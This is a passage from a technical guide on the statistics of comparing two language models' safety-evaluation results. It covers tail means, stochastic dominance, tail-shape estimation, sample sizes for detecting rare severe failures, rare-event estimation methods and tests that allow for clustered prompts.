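The differences in the running example don't determine the tail means, so suppose the better output in every pair scores 0. B then has six scores of 10 and 47 of 1, and A has 47 of 1.

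| Worst share of outputs | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 6.40 | 5.40 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 3.70 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| 100% (the mean) | 0.47 | 1.07 | 0.60 |

A narrow tail makes the gap look larger, so the evaluator should choose the share in advance, as with a threshold.

The bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between the two tail means:

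1. Draw 100 pairs at random with replacement, keeping A's and B's scores on each prompt together.
2. Find the worst ten of A's scores and the worst ten of B's, which may come from different prompts.
3. Subtract A's average from B's.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

In the running example, the observed difference is 5.4 and the interval runs from about 1.8 to 9.0. The interval is this wide because the number of severe pairs typically ranges from two to eleven across resamples.

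Resampling whole pairs matters when the models fail on the same prompts. Suppose both models score 10 on the same three prompts, B also scores 10 on two others, and every other score is 0. The tail means are 3 for A and 5 for B. If the evaluator resamples whole pairs, the three shared failures largely cancel, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Resampling each model's scores separately doubles that to 2.8. Nitsure and colleagues point out that the variances can't simply be added when models answer the same prompts, and they give a corrected formula for their own tests, but their published algorithm still resamples each model separately.

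As with the mean, the bootstrap gives a one-sided p-value that is too small, about 0.002. A safer test randomly swaps the scores within pairs and recalculates both tail means. The difference reaches 5.4 only when all six severe outputs land on B's side, so p is again 1/64. This tests whether the models behave alike on every prompt, not whether their tail means are equal. The evaluator can report the swap test's p-value with the bootstrap interval, noting that the interval's lower end is only approximate.

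Tail means are less precise than overall means even in large samples, because they depend on fewer outputs. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored four language models for toxicity on 30,000 prompts each and tested which pairs were practically equal. Three of the six pairs passed when compared on their overall means. For two of those three, the interval for the difference in mean toxicity among the worst tenth of outputs was too wide to confirm practical equality, even though the observed differences were small and Zhou allowed twice as large a difference for tail means.

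### Stochastic dominance

Choosing one share of worst outputs is somewhat arbitrary. Stochastic dominance avoids the choice by comparing the models at every share. Model A has first-order dominance over model B if its severity is no higher than B's at every percentile. It has second-order dominance if its tail mean is no higher than B's at every share, from the single worst output to the whole sample. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance. Anyone who is risk-averse (has a concave utility function) will prefer a model with second-order dominance.

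In the table above, A's tail mean is lower at every share, so A has second-order dominance in the sample. Often neither model has it. For example, in the earlier variant where A scores 1 and B scores 0 on the 94 ordinary prompts, B's tail mean is higher for shares below 60% and lower for shares above it.

Nitsure and colleagues handle such cases with a violation ratio, which measures how far the data depart from dominance. Let G(p) be the tail mean at share p multiplied by p. The violation ratio for the claim that A dominates B is

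∫ (G_A − G_B)² over the shares where A is worse ÷ ∫ (G_A − G_B)² over all shares.

A ratio of 0 means that A dominates B, and a ratio of 1 means the reverse. In the variant just described, the ratio is about 0.26. The evaluator can set a maximum ratio in advance (Nitsure and colleagues tried 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4) or use their relative test, which, for two models, ranks the one with a ratio below one half first. That test would rank A first here, although A's average severity is higher. A dominance ranking therefore involves a judgement about how much the tail should count, even though the evaluator doesn't have to choose a share.

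Nitsure and colleagues applied the method to 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality scores into one. They compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. Flan-T5 was sixth by mean win rate but last by second-order dominance. StableLM fell from eighth to eleventh, ChatGLM rose from fourth to second, and Open Assistant was first on both measures.

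A win rate has the same weakness as the sign test, because a narrow win offsets a disastrous loss. This weakness probably explains more of Flan-T5's drop in rank than the extra weight on tails does, since the first-order ranking, which lacks that weight, already placed it eleventh. The scores measured how well the models followed instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about rare harmful outputs.

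The same paper also compares models on toxicity, which is closer to safety testing. Five models each completed 20,000 prompts ten times, and half of the prompts were toxic. On the full set, the first-order and second-order dominance tests ranked the models identically. Scoring the prompt together with the completion, instead of the completion alone, moved Falcon 40B from fourth place to second. In these data, changing what was scored affected the rankings more than changing the dominance test.

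The theory behind the dominance tests assumes large samples and smoothly distributed scores. Severity scores with eleven whole-number levels aren't smoothly distributed, and six failures are too small a sample of the tail. For a small safety comparison, the violation ratio is better used to describe the sample than to calculate a p-value.

### Two tails are not the tail of the differences

Tail means and dominance don't depend on which prompt produced each score. In the earlier example, A scores 10 on six prompts, B scores 10 on six other prompts, and both score 0 on the rest. The models differ on twelve prompts, but their scores have the same distribution. If both had scored 10 on the same six prompts, the tail means would be the same, but the models would not differ on any prompt.

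The tail mean of the differences separates these two cases. In the first, the ten largest values of D are six of +10 and four zeros, so their average is 6, while the difference between the models' tail means is 0. In the second, the tail mean of D and the difference between the tail means are both 0. The tail mean of D is always at least the difference between the tail means. B's tail mean is its average on its ten worst prompts, which equals A's average on those prompts plus the average of D on them. A's average there can't exceed A's tail mean, and the average of D there can't exceed the tail mean of D.

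A large tail mean of D is therefore not evidence that B is more dangerous than A. Reversing the models also gives 6 in the first case. Someone choosing which model to release should compare the two models' tails, since the total harm from severe outputs would be about the same with either. Someone replacing A with B in an existing product may care more about the differences, because six kinds of request that used to be safe no longer are.

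### Tail shape

Two models with the same mean and the same tail mean could still differ in how much worse their worst outputs can get. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values, describes this with a number called the tail index, ξ. Above a high threshold, the share of outputs that exceed it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. When ξ is 0, the share falls exponentially, and when ξ is negative, severity has an upper limit. A positive ξ means a heavy tail. With σ = 1, about 0.7% of the outputs above the threshold exceed it by more than 5 if ξ is 0, compared with about 8% if ξ is 0.5.

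Zhou tested whether the tail index adds anything to the mean and the tail mean. Four models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families each completed 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity dataset, and the Detoxify classifier scored the completions. Before the main runs, Zhou set five conditions for a valid comparison. The two models' means had to be practically equal, their worst-tenth means had to be practically equal, each model needed at least 500 outputs above the threshold, the formula had to fit the data, and the estimate of ξ had to stay stable when the threshold moved. If a pair met all five, its tail indices also had to differ by more than 0.10, with intervals that didn't overlap.

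An earlier pilot shows why the minimum number of outputs matters. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy that received random noise in its input. With 2,000 prompts for each version and a threshold at the 95th percentile, only 100 outputs per version exceeded it. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a gap of 0.28, even though the formula fitted both sets of data well. With 30,000 prompts, the gap was 0.009.

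Zhou derives the number of outputs above the threshold that each model needs for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (gap in ξ)².

For a gap of 0.10 and ξ near 0, the formula gives about 1,570 outputs above the threshold. Getting that many takes about 31,400 prompts if 5% of outputs exceed the threshold, or about 26,000 if 6% do, as with B's severe failures in the running example. If ξ is near 0.9, as the pilot suggested, the required number of outputs rises to about 5,700. Both counts are minimums for Zhou's rule, which is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 outputs above the threshold, the rule detected a true gap of 0.10 less than half the time.

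The high estimates of ξ were wrong for another reason. Detoxify's scores are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, and very toxic outputs pile up just below that limit. A violent threat, a rant about football and a quoted argument all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. On these raw scores, the estimates of ξ for the four models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, and three of the four models failed the test of fit. Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, all four models passed the test of fit, and the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

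A severity scale from 0 to 10 also has an upper limit, and the conversion makes a score of exactly 10 infinite. An evaluator using such a scale therefore can't estimate tail shape this way.

Zhou also found a false positive that depended on the threshold. On the converted scores, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.139 at the 97th percentile, but no pair passed at any of the other four thresholds. The stability condition ruled out the result because Qwen's estimate changed too much when the threshold moved.

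Only that pair had practically equal means and tail means, and its gap of 0.095 at the 99th percentile was just below the minimum of 0.10. Zhou chose that percentile after seeing the data and doesn't claim that the models' tails have the same shape. The top 1% of 30,000 outputs is only 300, which is below Zhou's minimum of 500. By the formula above, 300 outputs are enough to detect only gaps of about 0.23 or more. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that tail shape never matters. The evidence that small samples and bounded scores can produce false differences in tail shape is much stronger.

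## How many prompts are needed

Estimating the shape of a tail takes tens of thousands of prompts. Detecting that model B fails more often than model A can take far fewer, and the number depends mainly on how often each model fails when the other doesn't.

### When only B fails

If B fails severely on a share q of prompts and A never does, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level needs at least five failures, because k failures by B alone give p = 1/2^k. Planning for an average of five isn't enough, because when q is 1%, 500 prompts produce five failures on average but five or more only 56% of the time.

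The number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the expected number is λ, the chance of at least five is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

This reaches 80% when λ is about 6.7. Since λ = nq, the evaluator needs

n ≈ 6.7/q.

With a one-sided test, an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate of q takes about 6.7/q prompts, or about 670 prompts for a rate of 1% and 6,700 for a rate of 0.1%. A 90% chance takes 8.0/q prompts. A two-sided test needs six failures, so an 80% chance of detection takes 7.9/q prompts.

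A better-known rule is that 3/q prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 300 prompts, which have only an 18% chance of containing the five failures the test needs. An evaluation large enough to show that B sometimes fails can therefore be much too small to show that B is worse than A.

The evaluator has to guess q in advance, and guessing too high leaves the test with less power than planned. If the true rate is 0.5% instead of 1%, the power of a test with 670 prompts falls from 80% to 25%. The running example is also slightly too small for 80% power. If B's true failure rate is 6%, a new set of 100 prompts would give a significant result 72% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 111.

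### When both models fail

Let b now be the share of prompts on which only B fails, and c the share on which only A fails. In n prompts, B's failures outnumber A's by n(b − c) on average, with a standard deviation of about √[n(b + c)]. To detect the gap reliably, the average excess has to be z_α + z_β standard deviations. For a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.64, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. Solving for n gives

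n = (z_α + z_β)² × (b + c)/(b − c)².

With b = 1% and c = 0.2%, this is 6.18 × 0.012/0.008², or about 1,160 prompts. A few failures by A nearly double the number of prompts, and the number rises steeply as the two rates get closer:

| Only B fails | Only A fails | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | never | 670 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1,160 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3,710 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 27,800 |
| 0.1% | never | 6,700 |
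| 0.1% | 0.02% | 11,600 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of prompts needed when failures are rare because it relies on a normal approximation. In the second case, the exact test has about 76% power with 1,160 prompts and needs roughly 100 more to reach 80%. If A never fails, the formula gives 6.2/b and the exact calculation gives 6.7/b, so the table uses the exact calculation in those rows.

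Pairing can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed because prompts on which both models fail don't appear in the formula. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model when each model gets its own prompts. Pairing barely changes this number if the models' failures are unrelated. But if B fails on every prompt that A fails on, plus an equal number of others, b is 0.5% and c is zero, so 1,340 shared prompts are enough.

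False flags have the opposite effect, because they add to both b and c. In the earlier example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, B's true failure rate is 0.3% and A's is zero. The evaluator would need about 16,000 prompts if they used the judge's flags unreviewed, but about 2,240 if people reviewed every flag and removed the false ones.

For a test on average severity, the equivalent formula is

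n = [(z_α + z_β) × σ/δ]²,

where δ is the mean difference and σ is the standard deviation of the differences. In the running example, δ is 0.6 and σ is 2.58, so n is about 114, almost the same as for counting severe failures.

### Whether existing benchmarks are large enough

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applies these formulas to public leaderboards. For each pair of models it calculates N*, the number of questions that would give a two-sided 5% test 80% power to detect a gap as large as the observed one. It counts the pair as unresolved if the two models were scored on fewer than N* questions.

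On four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models were unresolved. These included every gap of up to 2 percentage points and none above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved. Adjusting for the tendency of questions in the same subject to favour the same model raised that number to 6.

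A pair is resolved only if its gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, but a two-sided test needs only 1.96 for significance, so a result can be both significant and unresolved. In the running example, the gap is 2.3 standard errors and the ratio is 0.69, which means the evaluation has about two-thirds of the prompts it would need to detect a gap of this size reliably. For a single pair, the ratio gives the same information as the p-value on a more practical scale. A low ratio is not evidence that the models are equal. The ratio also depends on the observed gap, which may differ from the true one, so an evaluator planning a new comparison should start from the smallest gap that would matter.

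The MMLU-Pro data also show how much the required number of prompts depends on how often the two models disagree. For two neighbouring models with a gap of 1.73 points, one was right and the other wrong on 360 questions, and N* was 778. Another neighbouring pair had a slightly larger gap of 1.88 points but disagreed in this way on 3,134 questions, and N* was 5,787.

Across the 40 leaderboard comparisons, the paired calculation typically required fewer than half as many questions as Miller's formula for unpaired scores (the median ratio was 2.15). But a common shortcut for paired data, multiplying the sample size per model from an unpaired calculator by one minus the correlation between the models' scores, gives too small a number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, three of the five tools tested lead to 515 questions. The correct number is 1,028, because the variance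 of the difference depends on the variance of both models' scores and those tools' formula includes only one. The paper doesn't claim that published evaluations have made this mistake.

These results are for accuracy, and even the two most similar MMLU-Pro models differed on 52 questions. In three trials on real leaderboard data, the recommended numbers of questions gave 80% to 83% power. A safety evaluation with five or six discordant pairs is well outside the range of these checks, so its planner should use the exact calculation.

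### Adding prompts after seeing the scores

Running more prompts until the result is significant raises the false alarm rate. An evaluator who has found three failures by B and none by A may be inclined to do this. Suppose the two models are equally bad, and the evaluator repeats the one-sided exact test after every discordant pair, stopping as soon as p is below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm within the first 20 discordant pairs is then about 10%.

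*Resolution Diagnostics* also tries a test that stays valid however often the evaluator looks at the data. In the paper's simulations, this test needed about twice as many prompts on average as a test with a fixed sample size. If all the failures were B's, it would reject the null hypothesis after eight failures, while an ordinary two-sided test would need six. A simpler option is to plan two looks and require p to be below 0.025 at each. For a one-sided test, that raises the minimum from five failures to six.

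### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

The evaluator can spend a fixed budget on new prompts or on sampling more outputs from the existing ones. Wang's division of the variance also applies to paired differences. With n prompts and K outputs per model on each,

variance of the mean difference = (V_prompts + V_outputs/K)/n,

where V_prompts comes from the choice of prompts and V_outputs from random variation between outputs. If the total T = nK is fixed, this equals (K × V_prompts + V_outputs)/T, which is smallest when K is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, on the assumption that new prompts are independent and cost nothing.

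For rare failures, the cost of repeating prompts depends on how the failures are distributed. B might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, or it might always fail on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. In both cases 1% of its outputs are severe. Suppose that A never fails, each model produces 1,000 outputs, and the evaluator counts the prompts on which B fails at least once. The chance of getting the necessary five is:

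| Design | B fails 1% of the time on every prompt | B always fails on 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one output each | 97% | 97% |
| 100 prompts, ten outputs each | 97% | 0.3% |

If failures are spread thinly across many prompts, another output from an old prompt is about as useful as a new prompt. If they are concentrated in a few, extra outputs from the same prompt only repeat the first result. New prompts are therefore the safer choice when the evaluator doesn't know how the failures are distributed.

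Rerunning the prompts on which B failed can help show whether it fails on them rarely or consistently. If B fails on a prompt 1% of the time, it has only an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 more outputs, whereas if it always fails on the prompt, all 20 will be failures. The evaluator shouldn't count these reruns as new evidence in the test, because B's failures determined which prompts to rerun.

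Small changes in wording can make a real model much more likely to fail. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests better at getting harmful answers. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes got a harmful answer from Phi-4 about once in a million outputs, but the estimated rate for its most effective rewording was 19%. Sampling the original request 1,000 times would almost certainly have missed the failure. Rewording a prompt can therefore reveal more than repeating it, although the rewordings aren't independent prompts.

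Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. If writing a prompt costs as much as r scored pairs of outputs, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

K = √(r × V_outputs/V_prompts).

For example, if r is 9 and V_outputs is four times V_prompts, the best K is 6. Repeats are also necessary if the evaluator wants to know what an attacker can get by sending the same prompt many times.

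*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined the trade-off between adding questions and rewording them on MMLU. The choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the recommended design added questions first and reworded them only after all 200 available questions were in use. A design that never reworded questions stopped improving at that point.

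Many planning methods begin with a pilot, which works poorly for rare failures. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which tests AI agents that look up documents before answering, uses two earlier runs of the agent on each of 96 questions to forecast the precision of other designs. If B fails on 1% of prompts, a pilot of that size will often include no failures, and the forecast would greatly understate the variance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes sampling every question a few times and then giving more samples to the questions whose results varied most. But a prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time will usually give ten harmless outputs in a row, so its estimated variance would be zero and it would get no further samples.

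Whatever the design, the evaluator has to report whether the failure rate is per prompt or per output. Kaur describes a test from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card in which the model answered 328 prompts five times each. On four prompts, at least one answer was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but the card doesn't give the count needed to calculate it.

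### What a clean result can show

If B has no severe failures, the evaluator may want to claim that it is safe. Kaur calculates how much evidence such a result provides. Suppose that B's failure rate is either p or half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts, this factor is about 1/14 at p = 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, and 0.77 at p = 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts at p = 1% and 1,386 at p = 0.1%.

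This limits what benchmarks can establish. If the evaluator can run at most N prompts, no clean result can halve the odds when p is below about 1.4/N. With 100,000 prompts, the limit is about 1.4 failures per 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is rarer than this, because nobody knows the true rates. If a danger is that rare, Kaur argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

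A test that compares two possible failure rates can favour the lower one even after a failure. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average.

Kaur's limit concerns one model and two hypothetical rates. Comparing A and B would require hypotheses about the gap between them. If neither model fails on 1,000 shared prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that B fails alone on no more than about 0.3% of similar prompts. This rules out a large disadvantage for B but does not show which model is safer.

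Better ways of eliciting failures can help more than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. The evaluator would have to measure both success rates, and Kaur says that developers almost never report even the rate against unsafe models.

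### Failures too rare to sample directly

If B fails once in a million prompts, the 6.7/q rule gives a sample size of 6.7 million prompts. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such rates with far fewer outputs, but none is yet a test for comparing two models.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model would produce harmful outputs. They sample from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweight those outputs. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt.

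Comparing A and B this way would require the weights of both models, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial systems. The evaluator would also need an altered version of each model. If the alteration brought out more of B's failure modes than A's, B could look worse just because its estimate missed fewer failures. The evaluator could check for this by sampling both models directly on prompts where failures are common enough to count. False flags would also be an even bigger problem at such low rates.

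Another approach is to extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour and fits a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale. Let Q(n) be the level that this probability exceeds for one prompt in n. In the paper's model, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If it is 8 for one prompt in 100 and 4 for one in 1,000, the forecast for one in 10,000 is 2. These values correspond to probabilities of 0.03%, 1.8% and 13.5%, so a test of 1,000 prompts with no routine failures could still predict a serious failure in a larger deployment.

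The method can forecast failures whether they are concentrated in a few prompts or spread thinly over many. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk over many prompts can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast for misuse was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

An error of that size is tolerable for a warning but too large for most comparisons. If A's forecast were ten times too low and B's ten times too high, two identical models could appear to differ by a factor of 100. Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models that write attacks, rather than between two models under attack. Choosing by forecast identified the better attacker for a given budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. The success rate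 was 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

To compare A and B with such forecasts, an evaluator would need prompts from the same source for both models and an interval for the difference between the forecasts. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Resampling whole prompts and refitting both lines might provide such an interval, but it could be very wide with only ten points per line.

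Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduce a method called RARETRAP that needs only a model's replies. It works as follows:

1. Turn random numbers into 1,000 short prompts, using the vocabulary of a small separate model called the surrogate, and score the replies.
2. Keep the most severe tenth.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the reply is still at least that severe, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
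4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the replies pass the target threshold.
5. Multiply the final share by 0.1 for every completed round.

For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 6,000 tokens. They raised the cutoff in three rounds, to 492, 1,022 and then 2,243 tokens, and about 23% of the final set reached 6,000. Their estimate from 3,700 replies was therefore 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. Direct sampling would take about 29,000 prompts to produce an average of 6.7 replies that long.

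Using the same surrogate for every model makes the estimates comparable, because every model starts from the same distribution of prompts. But the choice of surrogate can change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to produce extremely repetitive text under one surrogate, and seven times as likely under another. Eshra and colleagues say that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

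The method has been tested only on excessive length and repetition, and applying it to harm would require a severity score with many levels. If every reply is either a plain refusal scoring 0 or a complete failure scoring 10, there are no intermediate cutoffs for the method to use. Tied scores can also bias the estimate. The two models' prompts diverge after the first round because the method searches for each model's failures separately, so an evaluator could no longer pair the scores. To learn whether a gap between the estimates is larger than the variation between runs, the evaluator would have to repeat the whole procedure several times for each model.

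## When pairs are not independent of one another

The sample-size formulas and most of the tests assume that the pairs are independent. Many test sets break this assumption because their prompts come in groups. If one wording gets past B's refusals, it will probably work again when the evaluator changes a name or a place. Ten such failures are much weaker evidence of how B behaves on other prompts than ten failures on unrelated prompts.

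### Where dependence comes from

Templates are a common source of dependence between pairs. In *BioDisclose*, for example, Zhu and colleagues used four kinds of framing, such as role-play or an academic paper, and five variants of each, so each of the 24 scenarios has 20 prompts with the same harmful aim.

Conversations create a stronger kind of dependence, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. A model that agrees to help in the second turn will often keep helping in the third. The two models' conversations also differ after the first reply, so their later replies aren't answers to the same prompt. It is usually better to give each conversation one score, such as the severity of its worst reply, and to treat the two models' conversations as one pair.

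Similar problems arise with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Tasks set in the same simulated company share its files, software and bugs. In a single run, an agent may take ten harmful actions as steps in one plan.

In a paired comparison, a cluster is a group of pairs whose score differences tend to be similar. If a prompt template makes both models' answers 3 points more severe, subtraction removes the effect. But if the template affects only B, the effect stays in the differences and makes those pairs dependent. This is likely when B has a specific weakness that A lacks.

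### The design effect

Suppose that each cluster contains s pairs, that every difference has variance σ², and that any two differences in the same cluster have correlation r. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of s variances and s(s − 1) covariances:

sσ² + s(s − 1)rσ² = sσ² × [1 + (s − 1)r].

The factor in brackets, the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent pairs. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so a hundred pairs carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. A one-sided test at the 5% level that ignores the clusters will then raise false alarms about 17% of the time.

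Adding more prompts to the same clusters soon stops helping. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the evaluation is never worth more than 40 independent pairs, however many variants of each template there are. Adding new templates raises this limit.

Miller measured how clustering affected the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The table shows how many times larger the standard error was when Miller allowed for clusters. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

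| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP but is worth almost three times as many independent ones. The ratios apply to one model's average score, so they may be larger or smaller for the difference between two models. Miller also gives a formula for paired differences, which is equivalent to

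standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of D − D̄ within the cluster)²].

The formula doesn't require an estimate of r, and it works when clusters have different sizes. It sums the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring. If B is unusually bad throughout a cluster, the deviations add up and the standard error grows, whereas deviations with mixed signs mostly cancel.

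Suppose the 100 pairs in the running example form 20 clusters of five, one for each prompt template, and B mishandles two of the templates. Three of the six severe differences fall in one cluster and three in another, while the small positive and negative differences are spread evenly. The mean difference is still 0.6, but its standard error rises from 0.26 to about 0.41. The 95% interval, which ran from 0.09 to 1.11, now runs from about −0.2 to 1.4 and includes zero.

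### A limitation of mixed models

Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed model for clustered evaluations, which is a regression that estimates how much of the variation comes from clusters and how much from individual questions. In his simulations with 250 clusters, accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error of one model's average score by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on cluster size and the strength of the correlation.

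His version gives each cluster a single effect that both models share, which cancels when the evaluator subtracts A's score from B's. It therefore does not account for a template on which only B fails. To account for one, the evaluator would have to add a term that lets the gap between the models vary by cluster.

Estimating such terms is also hard when failures are rare. Mandujano Reyes found that when yes-or-no scores are only weakly clustered, software can estimate the variation between clusters as zero, as if there were no clustering. Miller's formula avoids this problem because it uses the observed differences directly, but it still needs enough clusters for a normal approximation.

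### Flipping whole clusters

A sign-flip test can allow for clusters without a normal approximation or an estimate of r:

1. Assign every pair to a cluster before looking at the scores.
2. Add up the differences within each cluster.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster and reverse the sign of its total if the coin lands tails. This is the same as reversing every difference in the cluster together.
4. Add up the cluster totals, then repeat and calculate the p-value as in the ordinary sign-flip test.

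The null hypothesis is that each cluster's differences were just as likely to occur with all their signs reversed. The test allows any dependence within a cluster but requires the clusters to be independent of one another.

In the clustered version of the running example, the two affected clusters each total about 30. Both totals stay positive in a quarter of the patterns, and in a little more than half of those the grand total reaches 60. If either total turns negative, the small differences would have to add up to about 60, which almost never happens. The p-value is therefore about 0.54/4, or 0.13, compared with 0.01 when each pair has its own coin toss.

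The clustered standard error gives a smaller p-value, about 0.07, because it relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when two clusters contain almost all the evidence. Giving more weight to severe differences doesn't solve the problem either, because the two affected clusters keep their signs in a quarter of the patterns whichever statistic is used.

The p-value depends mostly on how many clusters contain the six failures. The last column applies when the models tie on every other prompt.

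| Clusters containing the six failures | p, running example | p, all other differences zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The last column follows the 1/2^k rule for independent pairs, except that k is now the number of clusters in which B is worse. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least five affected clusters, and a two-sided test needs six. A template counts as one coin toss whether B fails on it once or 50 times.

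Sample sizes should also be planned in templates rather than pairs. If B fails on a share q of templates and A never fails, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 6.7/q templates. If B fails on one template in ten, that is 67 templates, but the clustered example has only 20.

### When separate flips are still valid

Even when prompts share a template, flipping pairs separately can be a valid way to test whether the models differ on these particular prompts. It is valid if the evaluator sends each prompt in a fresh chat and samples the outputs at random, because the randomness in one output then doesn't affect any other. In the running example, p would be 0.01 even if all the failures were in two templates.

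That result would be good evidence that B is worse on those two templates, but weak evidence that it would be worse on others. The evaluator has to flip whole clusters to draw conclusions about new templates. Flipping whole clusters is also necessary when one output affects another, as in a conversation or an agent run, because the differences are then dependent even if the two models are identical.

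Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomization. If a team picked passages at random and wrote five questions about each, the unit is the passage. Safety teams rarely choose anything at random, so they have to consider what would differ in a new test set. If the templates would be new, the template is the unit. Using clusters that are too large usually only reduces power, but using ones that are too small can raise the false alarm rate.

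### Signed-rank tests for clusters

The Wilcoxon test and other rank tests also have versions for clustered data. *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of the signed-rank test, one that Bernard Rosner, Robert Glynn and Mei-Ling Ting Lee published in 2006 and one that Somnath Datta and Glen Satten published in 2008.

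Rosner, Glynn and Lee rank all the nonzero differences by absolute size, ignoring the clusters. They give each rank the sign of its difference, add up the signed ranks within each cluster, and flip the signs of these cluster totals to get a p-value. As with the ordinary Wilcoxon test, the p-value can be exact when there are few clusters. When there are many, the sum of the cluster totals divided by the square root of the sum of their squares is approximately normal.

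If clusters differ in size, the test uses each cluster's average signed rank and gives less weight to less precise averages. It assumes that the correlation is the same in every cluster. A cluster of 20 pairs gets four times the weight of a cluster of five if the correlation is zero, but only about 1.1 times the weight if it is 0.5.

Datta and Satten's test calculates the ordinary Wilcoxon statistic for every possible way of picking one pair from each cluster, then averages the results. This gives every cluster the same weight, whatever its size.

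The choice between the tests matters most when cluster size is informative, meaning that differences tend to be larger or smaller in large clusters than in small ones. This can easily happen in safety testing, because red-teamers may write more variants of a template that works on B, and conversations may last longer when B complies. Suppose a test set has 50 variants of each of two templates, on which B is worse, and five variants of each of 20 others, on which B is slightly better. B is then worse on half the prompts but on only 9% of the templates.

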